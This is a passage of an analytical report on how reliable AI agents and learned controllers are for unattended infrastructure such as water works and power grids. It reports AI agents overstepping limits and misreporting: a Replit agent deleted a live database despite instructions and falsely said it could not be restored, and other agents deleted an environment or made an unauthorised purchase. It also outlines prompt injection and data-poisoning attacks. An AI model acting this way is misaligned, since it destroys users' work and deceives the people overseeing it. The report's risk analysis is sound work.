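A controller that works half the time is useless, so what matters for infrastructure is how the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple answer. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of human work that a task contains. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

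S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀),

where T₅₀ is its 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with T₅₀ as the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. One mechanism that would produce this curve is a long chain of steps, all of which must succeed, with an agent that is poor at recovering from its own mistakes.

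Solving for the task length at which the success rate is p gives

T_p = T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5.

At 80% success the multiplier is 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The measured 80% horizons are shorter than that. The figures below for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord, and those for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 come from METR's report on GPT-5, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

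| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min |

Ord considered the difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be within the margin of error. But the results for the later models differ from the prediction in the same direction, and the four-to-sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues report is also wider than the threefold gap implied by a constant failure rate. Assuming a constant rate therefore seems to somewhat overestimate the length of tasks that AI models can complete with 80% success.

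METR's own curve has a second parameter, β, which lets it fit this gap:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β).

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon determines β, since T₅₀/T₈₀ = 4^(1/β). The next table shows the results of both formulas for a 27-hour horizon.

| Required success | Constant failure rate | METR's curve, 80% horizon 4 times shorter | METR's curve, 80% horizon 6 times shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
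| 80% | 8.7 hours | 6.8 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 3 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 16 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 13 seconds |
| 99.99% | 14 seconds | 10 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

At 80% success, the highest figure is about twice the lowest. At 99.99% it is about 20 times the lowest.

The constant-rate model also predicts how long each improvement should take. With Ord's original seven-month doubling time, every extra "nine" of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, say) takes around two years. At 3.6 months per doubling, it takes one year. This is the best case for fast progress. In the Princeton scores, by contrast, the shortfall in GAIA reliability was shrinking at a pace that would take around seven and a half years to cut it tenfold.

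### Can the data support claims about very high success rates?

Other measurements mostly can't show whether progress is slow at very high reliability. Kwa and colleagues say that their data are too limited to measure time horizons confidently even at 95% success. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result. The 2026 task set has 228 tasks, so at a 1% failure rate, about two broken tasks could account for every failure. METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at nearly the same pace (every 207 and 204 days in the 2025 paper). This is a reasonable guess, but extending the trend from 80% to 99.99% is a large extrapolation.

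Some evidence also suggests that the extrapolation fails for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, the constant-rate model predicts 15 times fewer failures on the 2-minute tasks than on the 30-minute ones. If difficulty really varies this little with task length, cutting a job into smaller pieces may improve reliability much less than the model predicts.

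*Humanity's First Exam* also fits the model badly. An agent with a 27-hour horizon should fail only 0.04% of tasks that take a person one minute. On questions that people can mostly answer at a glance, the best five AI models failed 2% to 4% of the time. The comparison is harsh, since Kelly and colleagues picked questions that AI models get wrong, and many of the questions involve images. Still, it shows that AI models can be unreliable on short tasks for reasons unrelated to length.

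The failure rate may not be constant either. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes a later analysis in which Ord concludes that the rate probably falls as a task goes on, but shows that METR's curves can't establish this. If every task had its own constant failure rate, with some tasks harder than others, the pooled curve could look exactly as if the rate fell during each task. Such a mixture would matter to a utility because the job it wants done could have a much higher failure rate than the average horizon suggests.

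### What happens when agents repeat long tasks?

METR's repeated runs give a rough check on Princeton's consistency results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reported that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This puts it between the steady agent and the erratic agent in the Princeton comparison. If its chances of success on the mixed tasks were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, its outcome consistency under Princeton's formula would be about 0.78, within the range the Princeton researchers found.

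In a 2026 analysis that Zhao cites, Merlet Echavarría examined how long tasks can be if an agent has to succeed in four runs out of four. On average across models, the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of doing this was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. If this ratio held for a model with an ordinary horizon of 27 hours, its four-run horizon would be between 11 and 12 hours. The two horizons would be equal for an agent that always got the same result on a given task, while the four-run horizon would be four times shorter for an agent with a constant failure rate that was the same for every task.

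Zhao's estimates suggest that this ratio may improve as models get better. They imply that the four-run horizon is about 2.5 times shorter than the ordinary one for the typical model in METR's 2026 data, but 2.0 times shorter for models with horizons of at least 100 minutes. Zhao declines to interpret this as a trend, because the mix of tasks could produce the difference. Many of the tasks are far shorter than a strong model's horizon, while most are longer than a weak model's. Even if the trend is real, the gain is modest compared with the growth of the horizon itself, which doubles every few months.

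Zhao also tested whether an agent does the same step equally well inside a longer task, which METR's data can't show. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through chains of arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next step. The first 24 steps of the 48-step chains were identical to the 24-step chains. With 100 chains run eight times each at both lengths, the model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued. The drop was larger for a second open model, gpt-oss-20b, whose success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in 96-step chains than in 48-step ones.

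The longer lists of numbers in the instructions caused most of the effect in the first model and about half in the second. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate fell to roughly that of the short chains. These are small models doing sums, so larger agents may behave differently. But a utility should probably be wary of an agent that carries a growing log of readings and past decisions through a whole shift. Starting the agent afresh for each decision might be safer, provided that something checks the plant state it is given.

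### How both readings can hold

Time horizons and the Princeton scores measure different things, so one can rise quickly while the other barely changes. For example, on a benchmark of 90 tasks, an older agent might always solve 30, never solve another 30 and have a 50% chance of solving each of the rest. A newer agent might always solve 55, never solve 5 and have a 50% chance on each of the other 30. Average accuracy would rise from 50% to 78%, but both agents would score 0.67 for outcome consistency because each gives inconsistent results on 30 of the 90 tasks.

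The newer agent may still be far more reliable at any given job. Suppose it always solves 25 of the 30 tasks on which the older agent was erratic, and is itself erratic mostly on tasks the older agent could never do. A company that needed one of those 25 tasks done could now depend on the agent to do it. An average over the whole benchmark doesn't show this improvement, because harder tasks have replaced those 25 in the erratic group.

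METR's horizon can grow without agents getting better at telling their good answers from their bad ones, because it doesn't depend on that ability. An agent could make a tenth as many mistakes and be no better at spotting the ones it still makes. The Princeton researchers found something like this on GAIA.

Besides using different definitions, METR and Princeton tested different tasks and models. METR's tasks are mainly in software, where developers can train models on automatically checked answers, and its November results include newer models than Princeton's. Some of the apparent disagreement may be because AI has improved faster at programming than at web research, or because reliability has risen since May. Running the Princeton tests on the latest models would help show whether reliability has risen.

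### What matters for unattended control

For a controller that nobody is watching, the failure rate on its own job matters most. The hourly scale in IEC 61508 limits this rate, counting only the failures that engineers classify as dangerous. If longer horizons carry over to physical equipment, they therefore matter more for infrastructure than flat consistency scores do.

The water works' agent makes 200 decisions a day. If each would take an operator a minute and the agent starts afresh every time, the constant-rate model predicts about 860 failures a year with the 59-minute horizon of early 2025 and 31 with a 27-hour horizon. For the 27-hour horizon, METR's curve gives between 45 and 240 failures a year, depending on how much shorter the 80% horizon is than the 50% horizon.

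If one failure in a hundred is dangerous, 31 failures a year means a dangerous one about every three years, which is 3.6 times the most SIL 1 allows. At 240 failures a year, the rate is 27 times that limit. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the agent would reach the limit in about seven months in the first case and just under two years in the second. These dates deserve very little trust because they apply a software result to a water works, assume the share of failures that are dangerous, and rely on the part of the curve that METR can't measure. They do show that a large shortfall could close quickly if the trend held, and that the timing depends heavily on failure rates nobody has observed.

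Repeatability matters because it determines how much operators can learn from a test about an agent's later behaviour. If an agent is erratic, one successful trial proves little, so they would need to repeat every scenario many times.

An unattended agent benefits from knowing when it is likely to be wrong only if something else can take over. At the water works, low confidence could trigger a switch to a fixed chlorine dose. The agent would then need to recognise its doubtful decisions within the time the process allows, and neither METR's time horizons nor *Humanity's First Exam* tests that ability.

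## How has AI performed in infrastructure so far?

Small learned models have controlled a few pieces of industrial equipment for years, and the companies involved report energy savings and no serious problems. On power grids, AI mostly produces forecasts and answers operators' questions. Companies that use LLM agents usually make them stop and wait for a person after a few steps. The record for narrow controllers is encouraging, but most of it comes from the companies that built or bought them, and it doesn't include a rate of dangerous failures for any system.

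### Learned controllers

Google was an early user. In 2016 it built a system that recommended settings for cooling its data centres, which staff then applied. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced the move from recommendations to direct control.

ITWeb reports that every five minutes, Google's AI system took readings from thousands of sensors and used neural networks to predict how different combinations of actions would change energy use. The system chose the actions that would use the least energy within a set of safety constraints, and local controls checked those actions again. According to DataCentreNews UK, operators could take back control from the AI at any time, and Google narrowed the range of settings the AI could choose from. After some months, Google reported average energy savings of about 30%.

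Outsiders have had trouble checking Google's results. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised the company's earlier claim of a 40% cut in cooling energy in 2016 because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it. It is also uncertain whether Google's system uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not classify it that way without a public primary source that confirms it.

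A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, has a longer and better described record. ENEOS Materials makes butadiene there, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Conventional controls ran most of the process, but at one distillation tower operators still had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes, to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. ENEOS and Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, gave this job to a reinforcement learning model. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, reports a 2026 talk by the ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura on how they did it:

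1. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's data and trained the model on it.
2. They checked the model's control actions. If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training.
3. For six months, operators reviewed the model's recommendations and typed in the settings they accepted.
4. The model then took direct control, within rule-based limits. The plant's existing alarms and interlocks (automatic safety cut-outs) stayed on, and operators could switch the model off.

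In early 2022 the model ran the tower for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product that missed its specification. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the model kept working for almost a year, through outdoor temperature changes of about 40°C and modifications to the plant during maintenance. It also used 40% less steam than manual control to hold the tower's liquid level. ENEOS then formally adopted the model, and Sakura said in 2026 that it had run for more than four years without model-related problems.

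At the operators' old pace, 35 days would take 3,360 rounds of valve adjustments. A controller with a 0.1% chance of spoiling the run in each round would have had only about a 3% chance of finishing the run cleanly, so this one must be quite reliable at this task. But in a control loop, the next adjustment can correct a small mistake, so the clean run doesn't mean that every adjustment was right, and it can't be compared directly with an LLM agent's success rate on separate tasks.

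Yokogawa has since used the same algorithm at a much larger site, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated AI agents were directly controlling acid gas removal there, which strips hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas. These agents are reinforcement learning models, not LLMs. Yokogawa again trained them on a simulator, then introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions still applied.

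The first results were a 10% to 15% cut in the use of steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the acid gases) and a cut of about 5% in electricity use. Yokogawa also reported far fewer manual interventions, but gave no number and didn't say how long the agents had been running. A detailed evaluation was still under way. Hydrogen sulphide is highly toxic, so a good long-term record at Fadhili would be more relevant to hazardous infrastructure than Google's record with cooling.

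Most other recent deployments control heating or cooling:

- **A production data centre.** *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites energy savings of 14% to 21% from a 2025 deployment of offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from past records instead of experimenting on live equipment.
- **Two commercial buildings.** *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes live experiments with the building-management company Trane Technologies, published in 2022. The model adjusted the targets of a trusted controller and didn't operate the cooling plant directly. The survey treats this as two field experiments, not as evidence of a broad, lasting rollout.
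- **Heating and cooling valves.** *From Data to Valves* (2026) reports a system that decides every five minutes what each valve in a building should do, within a built-in safety envelope. It learns from the building's own data without a simulator, and updates itself every night.

Nightly learning could help a controller adapt as a building changes, but it also makes the controller slightly different from the one engineers tested last month. In an office, a bad update would probably leave a room cold. A water utility would need a way to check each new version before it controlled the chlorine. ENEOS avoided this problem by keeping the same model in use, even after maintenance.

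### Forecasts and advice on power grids

Grid operators have been more cautious about control. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, uses machine learning mainly for forecasts. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two tools in use. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold. The other predicts demand from large flexible loads, which are big electricity users that can change their consumption quickly. Both update every hour and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead.

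Each forecast averages the results of seven fairly simple models, and a deep learning model adds a separate forecast for some extreme weather. Averaging helps when the models make different mistakes, but it helps less in conditions missing from the data that all seven learned from. People decide what to do with the forecasts, so a bad forecast can mislead them but can't directly switch anything off.

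ERCOT was also developing an AI tool to find errors in market prices. Most of these errors came from bad input data in the conventional automated software that decides, in real time, how much each power plant should generate. ERCOT's rule-based check was slow, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months.

ERCOT thinks LLMs could recommend emergency actions, including load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid. But it warns that LLMs are less reliable in critical applications because they are probabilistic and can process only a limited amount of text, and it wants experts to oversee them. ERCOT also faces obstacles that have little to do with the models, since much of its data is incomplete, inconsistent or hard to access, and few of its staff have machine learning skills. Slow adoption on the grid is therefore only weak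 evidence that the models are unreliable. ERCOT's newer work is also in planning. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for interconnection, the process of connecting new power plants and large customers to the grid.

LLMs are starting to appear in tools for control rooms. In March 2026 the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) presented aLLarMa, an assistant that answers plain-English questions about grid alarms. An operator might ask which alarms keep switching on and off, and the tool returns a table of matching alarms with an explanation written by an LLM. A 2026 update added basic suggested actions. EPRI (2026) describes the online version as early stage and demonstrates it on a single substation.

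EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the LLM and claims, without presenting test results, that its guardrails "eliminate hallucinations". The design should make it harder for the LLM to invent an alarm, since the operator can compare the explanation with the table. But the LLM could still misunderstand the question or explain a correct table badly. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), from the US national laboratory NLR, shows a similar alarm tool that adds maps, priorities and the time available for action. NLR next plans to fully automate the link between its grid assistant, eGridGPT, and a digital twin (a simulation that mirrors the real grid).

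The Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme for AI in science and energy, is funding much more of this work. The department's *Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy* sets goals of making grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improving the cost and reliability of electricity by at least 10%. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) lists real-time support for operators among the programme's aims. For example, a team led by Arizona State University will build an AI that assesses threats such as extreme weather and offers solutions to operators, according to KJZZ's *ASU researchers to lead team that wants to build AI* (2026).

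Other Genesis projects are about planning. POWER Magazine reports that 80% to 90% of applications to connect to the grid are deficient, and that the department is developing AI agents to help applicants fix errors before they submit. Brookhaven Lab leads a three-year, $14 million project to build a model that can simulate a billion scenarios a day for adding new loads. If one scenario in a million were wrong, the model would produce 1,000 wrong answers a day. Planners have time to check the important results with slower conventional software, but operators in an emergency may not. These are all research goals, so they don't yet show how well AI performs in infrastructure.

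New York may soon provide a clearer picture of how utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the regulators worry about risks including hallucinations, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". The uses they already knew of were mostly advisory, such as predicting outages and analysing drone images of trees near power lines.

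New York utilities had until mid-November to submit their first lists of AI systems and must then report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The commission wants to know what each system does, what kind of model it uses and which internal policies apply. The lists would show where utilities use AI, but not necessarily how often it fails.

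Wilden (2026), *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who says that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read ...". Wilden reports that uneven outputs and outputs that nobody can audit are holding back wider use. Without a usable log, an AI could make the same mistake many times before anyone noticed that the cases were related.

### LLM agents in simulators

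Simulators let researchers test how an LLM agent would affect a plant or grid without risking a real one. EPRI is experimenting with an assistant called Raphson, which runs grid studies in engineers' existing simulation software. After an engineer states an objective and approves a plan, Raphson creates a group of LLM agents that set up batches of simulations, fix basic problems and write a report. In one trial, the agents look for protective relays (devices that disconnect faulty equipment) that would operate wrongly.

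EPRI restarts each agent before its working text grows too long, to avoid the "dumb zone" described in the slides. The new agent gets the same objective and the latest files. This fits Zhao's finding that small models made more errors on the same arithmetic steps when those steps were part of a longer task. EPRI gives no success rates for Raphson, and a wrong result would go to an engineer rather than to a relay.

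*LC-Opt* (2025) is closer to plant control. It simulates the liquid cooling of a supercomputer so that researchers can compare reinforcement learning and LLM-based agents on the same job. It also proposes several steps between good simulator results and control of a real data centre. Developers would use the simulator to build guardrails that stop the agent from breaking temperature or power limits, then test the agent with real control hardware. Next, the agent would run in "shadow mode" at a real data centre, making decisions from live readings. The software would log these decisions and compare them with the existing controller's, without acting on them. Finally, the agent would take control in phases.

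Shadow mode is safe, but it doesn't show how the plant would respond to the agent's actions. If the agent would open a valve and the existing controller keeps it closed, the next readings show the effects of the closed valve. If opening it would have been a mistake, nobody learns whether the agent would have recovered. ENEOS's six months of human review tested more, because operators carried out the recommendations they accepted and could see the results.

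### How much freedom do deployed agents get?

Outside infrastructure, companies already use LLM agents for real work, but mostly with tight limits. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams that had agents in use and a survey of developers of 86 deployed systems, some of them pilots. Of the developers who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five.

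Such limits make sense if errors build up over a chain of steps, as in Ord's model. At 99% success per step, an agent that can't recover from errors completes ten steps about 90% of the time but 100 steps only 37% of the time. A person who checks the work every ten steps can catch an error before the agent builds on it.

The interviewed teams restrict their agents in other ways too. Sixteen of the 20 use workflows in which developers set the sequence of tasks in advance. One team's agents can read a live computer system but not change it, so they write bug reports for engineers. Another team's agent recommends fixes, and engineers carry them out. The only agent allowed to explore freely does so in a closed test environment, and its work must pass strict checks before it reaches the live system.

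Reliability was the developers' biggest challenge. Pan and colleagues found that teams deal with it mostly through these restrictions rather than better models. A newer model can make things worse because teams build their instructions and tests around the old one's habits, so some teams run the old model alongside its replacement. A utility that had spent a year validating an agent would face the same problem with every upgrade.

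Fifteen of the 20 agents could work in the background, and 66% of surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, which is too slow for many control loops. Finance, technology and corporate services were the most common fields, so the survey is mainly evidence about office work.

The sample is also small and probably skewed. Only 60 people answered the question about steps, many respondents came through the researchers' own networks, and teams whose agents had failed were less likely to be included. The survey closed in late 2025, so developers may have given newer models more freedom since then. Still, companies were giving their agents little independence even where mistakes would do far less harm than at a waterworks.

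### Three incidents

Limiting the number of steps an agent can take doesn't help much if one step can do all the damage. In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a live database while building an application for the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no further changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, and the agent wrongly reported that he couldn't restore them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. The company responded by separating test databases from live ones, a restriction that doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

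The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025, after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error instead, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It said the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one region.

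Both accounts could be true, since the permissions made the deletion possible and the agent chose to do it. A utility's customers would be affected the same way whichever cause the incident report listed. But the label affects the statistics, because a company that records such events as user error will report few AI failures.

The incident closest to physical infrastructure involved Waymo's driverless taxis. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Some of the taxis stopped in the streets and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service that evening. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. During the power cut, so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind.

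Waymo also said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they could do the task and mostly did. It said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. Waymo's crash statistics would not include cars that block traffic without hitting anything. Stopping is often the safe choice for a single car, but it is less safe for a city when many cars do it during an emergency.

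### What the record can't show

The published results mostly measure savings or successes, and a failure rate needs other figures as well.

| System | Reported result | Also needed for a failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google's data-centre cooling | About 30% energy savings | Hours under AI control, and how often local controls rejected an action |
| ENEOS's distillation tower | No model-related problems in over four years | Manual takeovers after the first 35 days, and how often the limits blocked an action |
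| Fadhili gas plant | 10% to 15% less amine and steam | Hours under AI control, and the number of alarms and shutdowns the agents caused |
| Waymo's cars in the power cut | More than 7,000 dark signals crossed | Number of dark signals at which a car got stuck |

Companies probably have some of these figures already. During ENEOS's six months of human review, for instance, operators accepted some recommendations and presumably rejected others. The share they rejected, and their reasons, would be better evidence of how reliable the model is than the steam savings are.

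Even a perfect record can be too short to show that a controller is reliable. Over four years, or about 35,000 hours, a controller with three times the rate of dangerous failures that SIL 1 allows would still have roughly a one-in-three chance of having none. The ENEOS record also covers the model together with its limits, alarms and interlocks. If one of those safeguards stopped a bad action without anyone noticing, the model alone would have been less reliable than the record suggests.

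The successful cases are also a favourable sample. Sakura's team looked for a process with a clear target, useful data and frequent manual work, and left alone the loops that conventional controls already handled well. This was sensible, but the result may not carry over to a job with poor data or rare emergencies. Vendors also have little reason to publicise trials their customers abandoned.

Failures are probably even less visible than successes. Waymo's stalled cars blocked public streets and Lemkin posted online about his database, but a bad recommendation that a control-room operator ignores leaves no public trace. US regulators require reports of crashes involving driverless cars and of major power grid disturbances, whatever their cause, but utilities have no comparable general duty to report an AI's errors and near misses. A short list of known incidents could therefore mean that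 AI rarely fails in infrastructure, or that few of its failures become public.

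## Which AI failures matter most in a physical system?

The failures that AI systems have most often are mostly not the ones that could do the most harm. An agent that words its advice differently each day may never damage anything, while one bad update to every substation in a region could cut off millions of people. Ranked by potential harm, the main failures come in roughly this order:

1. Many sites fail together because they share a model, an update or a cloud service.
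2. Attackers manipulate the AI.
3. The AI makes errors in rare conditions, or becomes less accurate as the plant changes.
4. It takes an action that nobody can undo or that nobody authorised.
5. It states something false, or reports work that it hasn't done.
6. Its answer arrives too late.
7. It acts differently on identical inputs.

This order is a judgement because nobody has the failure data to calculate it. Failures rank higher if they reach more people, leave less time to intervene or do permanent damage. A ranking by frequency would probably put the last item near the top, since Rabanser and colleagues found inconsistent results in all 15 models they tested.

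The harm from an AI failure also depends on what the AI is used for. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, rated the damage a compromised AI could do in several power transmission and distribution (T&D) tasks. Predicting when equipment needs maintenance got the lowest rating, because the main result would be early or missed repairs. Locating faults on power lines got a moderate-to-high rating, and autonomous real-time control got the highest.

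Stewart and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory also rated the harm of going without AI. They consider it high for fault detection, since outages could grow larger and last longer, and moderate for autonomous control. All these ratings are rough. For example, they rate the harm low for maintenance, even though they warn that going without AI there may lead to catastrophic equipment failures.

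### How one wrong action becomes a blackout

A tightly coupled system has little slack, so a change in one part quickly affects the others. The water works is fairly loosely coupled, because its storage tank gives staff time to notice a wrong dose. A power grid has very little slack, and when a line goes out of service, its power shifts to the remaining lines almost instantly.

Suppose a city needs 900 megawatts (MW) and gets it through four identical lines that can each safely carry 400 MW. A storm knocks out one line. An AI controller then mistakes a harmless disturbance for a fault and opens the breaker on a healthy line.

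| Event | Lines left | Load on each | Share of safe limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 4 | 225 MW | 56% |
| The storm knocks out a line | 3 | 300 MW | 75% |
| The AI opens a healthy line | 2 | 450 MW | 113% |
| An overloaded line trips | 1 | 900 MW | 225% |
| The last line trips | 0 | None | City loses power |

The two overloaded lines heat up, stretch and sag. After some minutes one of them touches a tree, and its protective relay disconnects it. The last line now carries more than twice its limit, so its relay disconnects it within seconds.

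Operators could stop the cascade by putting the healthy line back in service. They could also cut off 100 MW of demand, 11% of the city's total, to bring the two lines back to their limits. That would keep the power on for the rest of the city, but only if they did it before the next line tripped. After that, restoring power could take hours.

Real lines differ from one another, and real cascades also involve voltage and frequency, but the example shows how much the outcome depends on timing. Grid operators normally plan for the loss of any one line, so the storm does no harm by itself. The AI's mistake alone would also do no harm, because it would leave three lines carrying 300 MW each. Even after the storm, the mistake would be harmless on a mild day with 750 MW of demand, since the two remaining lines would carry 375 MW each. A controller could therefore make this mistake many times without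 causing harm.

AI may also make the coupling tighter. CISA lists a higher risk of cascading failure "due to tighter coupling of actions" among the possible effects of unreliable AI. If one system's output feeds another with no person or delay in between, an error can spread before anyone looks at it.

### Many sites failing together

Planning for the loss of any one line works because lines usually fail one at a time. A shared AI model can undermine this planning by causing what engineers call a common-cause failure. If two substations run the same model and it misclassifies the same disturbance at both, they could open two of the city's four lines within a second of each other. The remaining two would then be overloaded, even without a storm.

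Two utilities could buy different products without knowing that both use the same underlying model, get the same update overnight or depend on the same cloud provider. Stewart and colleagues point out that a single grid product may involve a vendor, a software integrator and the developer of the underlying model. Small utilities mostly buy such products and often lack the bargaining power to have them changed. CISA advises operators to ask their vendors for a list of software components and details of where the models run.

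Small errors can add up across many batteries. One 5 MW battery discharging by mistake will hardly affect the grid, but if 200 do so together, they add 1,000 MW at once, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Each controller might even be responding sensibly to the same dip in frequency, but together they would overcorrect. Stewart and colleagues list synchronised responses of this kind as a danger to the grid's frequency and voltage.

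Shared cloud services can also cause many systems to fail at once. Pendleton and colleagues say that several large cloud outages have already shown the danger of concentrating so many systems in a handful of companies. They also note that AI depends on infrastructure in turn, since it needs electricity, water and telecommunications. After a blackout, a utility that relied on cloud-based AI to restore power might be unable to reach it because the network link was down, even if the data centre had backup generators.

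The evidence that AI controllers sharing a model could fail together is mostly indirect. Cloud outages show that shared services fail, and Waymo's stalled taxis showed that many machines with the same software can get stuck together, but neither shows how often this would happen to AI controllers in plants. However, a vendor with hundreds of customers can test a model more thoroughly than a small utility could, and can send a fix to every site once one finds a fault. Shared models may therefore fail less often than separate ones but do far more damage when they fail.

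### Manipulation by attackers

Attackers can cause many of the other failures on purpose and time them to do the most damage. According to CISA, they may tamper with an AI system's data, its model or the software around it. LLMs are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that the model reads, such as an email or a maintenance note.

Stewart and colleagues warn that false frequency data could make a real-time grid controller separate two parts of the grid that should stay connected. The breakers would work correctly, but one side might be left with too little generation and the other with too much. An attack on a maintenance model would have slower, less dramatic effects. It might, for instance, make the model less sensitive to signs that a machine is overheating.

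A low error rate offers little protection against an attacker. If a model gets only one possible reading in a million wrong, it will rarely fail by chance, but an attacker who finds that reading can make it fail every time. Rabanser and colleagues left attacks out of their study, so their reliability scores don't show whether newer agents resist attacks better.

Conventional controls can also be attacked, and much of the defence, such as access control and encryption, is the same. AI gives attackers new ways in, and some of the resulting damage is hard to recognise. Stewart and colleagues describe small, persistent changes to training data that gradually weaken a controller's ability to stabilise the grid. Operators could mistake the decline for ordinary ageing of the model.

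### Rare conditions and gradual drift

Machine learning models tend to be weakest in conditions that are rare in their training data, and emergencies are rare in well-run plants. Stewart and colleagues give the example of a utility that wants to predict transformer failures but has records of only a dozen. Its engineers could add simulated failures, but simulations leave out the odd cases that nobody thought of. Simulation inaccuracies can also add up to around 10%.

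A generic model may fail to identify which changes matter. Frequency on the US grid usually stays between about 59.8 and 60.2 hertz, so a drop of 0.2 hertz is a major event. A model that processes frequency like any other column of numbers could classify the drop as noise.

Average accuracy can hide these errors. Suppose a demand forecast is off by 2% on 355 days of the year and by 15% on the ten hottest. Its average error is only 2.4%. But if the city needs 900 MW on one of those ten days, a 15% error is 135 MW, which is larger than the 100 MW overload that started the blackout in the example.

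These errors are especially dangerous because the conditions that cause them also strain the grid. A heatwave raises demand, reduces how much power the lines can carry and may take the model beyond its training data, all at the same time. Errors at random times would mostly occur when the grid had spare capacity.

Drift is a slower version of the same problem, in which the plant changes but the model still reflects the old conditions. CISA's examples include changes to a production process, and Stewart and colleagues describe how data centres have changed electricity demand. A data centre's load depends on how much computing its users want, not on the weather or the time of day.

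Suppose a model that predicts when a transformer will overheat was trained mostly on data from homes, where demand falls at night and lets the transformer cool. A data centre then opens nearby and draws power all night. If the model's predictions still include a nightly cooling period, they will underestimate the wear on the transformer's insulation, and the utility may schedule the replacement too late. The model never fails clearly enough at any one moment to trigger an alarm.

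Staff can also cause drift without meaning to. Stewart and colleagues warn that if a model keeps learning after installation, repairs and feedback from maintenance teams could teach it to ignore unusual readings.

The ENEOS controller kept working through large temperature changes and modifications to the plant, so drift isn't inevitable. Whether newer AI handles such changes better is mostly unknown. Robustness scores in the Princeton study were high, but Rabanser and colleagues say their tests cover only some of the changes agents meet in practice. A new date format is much easier to handle than a new kind of electricity demand.

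### Actions that nobody can undo

Some AI agents do things their users never approved. Besides the database that Replit's agent deleted, Rabanser and colleagues mention a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without the user's confirmation. A company can refund a purchase or restore a database from a backup, but a water utility can't recall contaminated water once it has reached people's homes.

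On the grid, an agent that wrongly opens a breaker can usually close it again. If it overloads a transformer until the insulation fails, the utility needs a new one, which may take a year or more to arrive. Stewart and colleagues therefore rate incidents partly by whether equipment can return to service quickly or needs replacing. They include equipment that still works but the utility no longer trusts.

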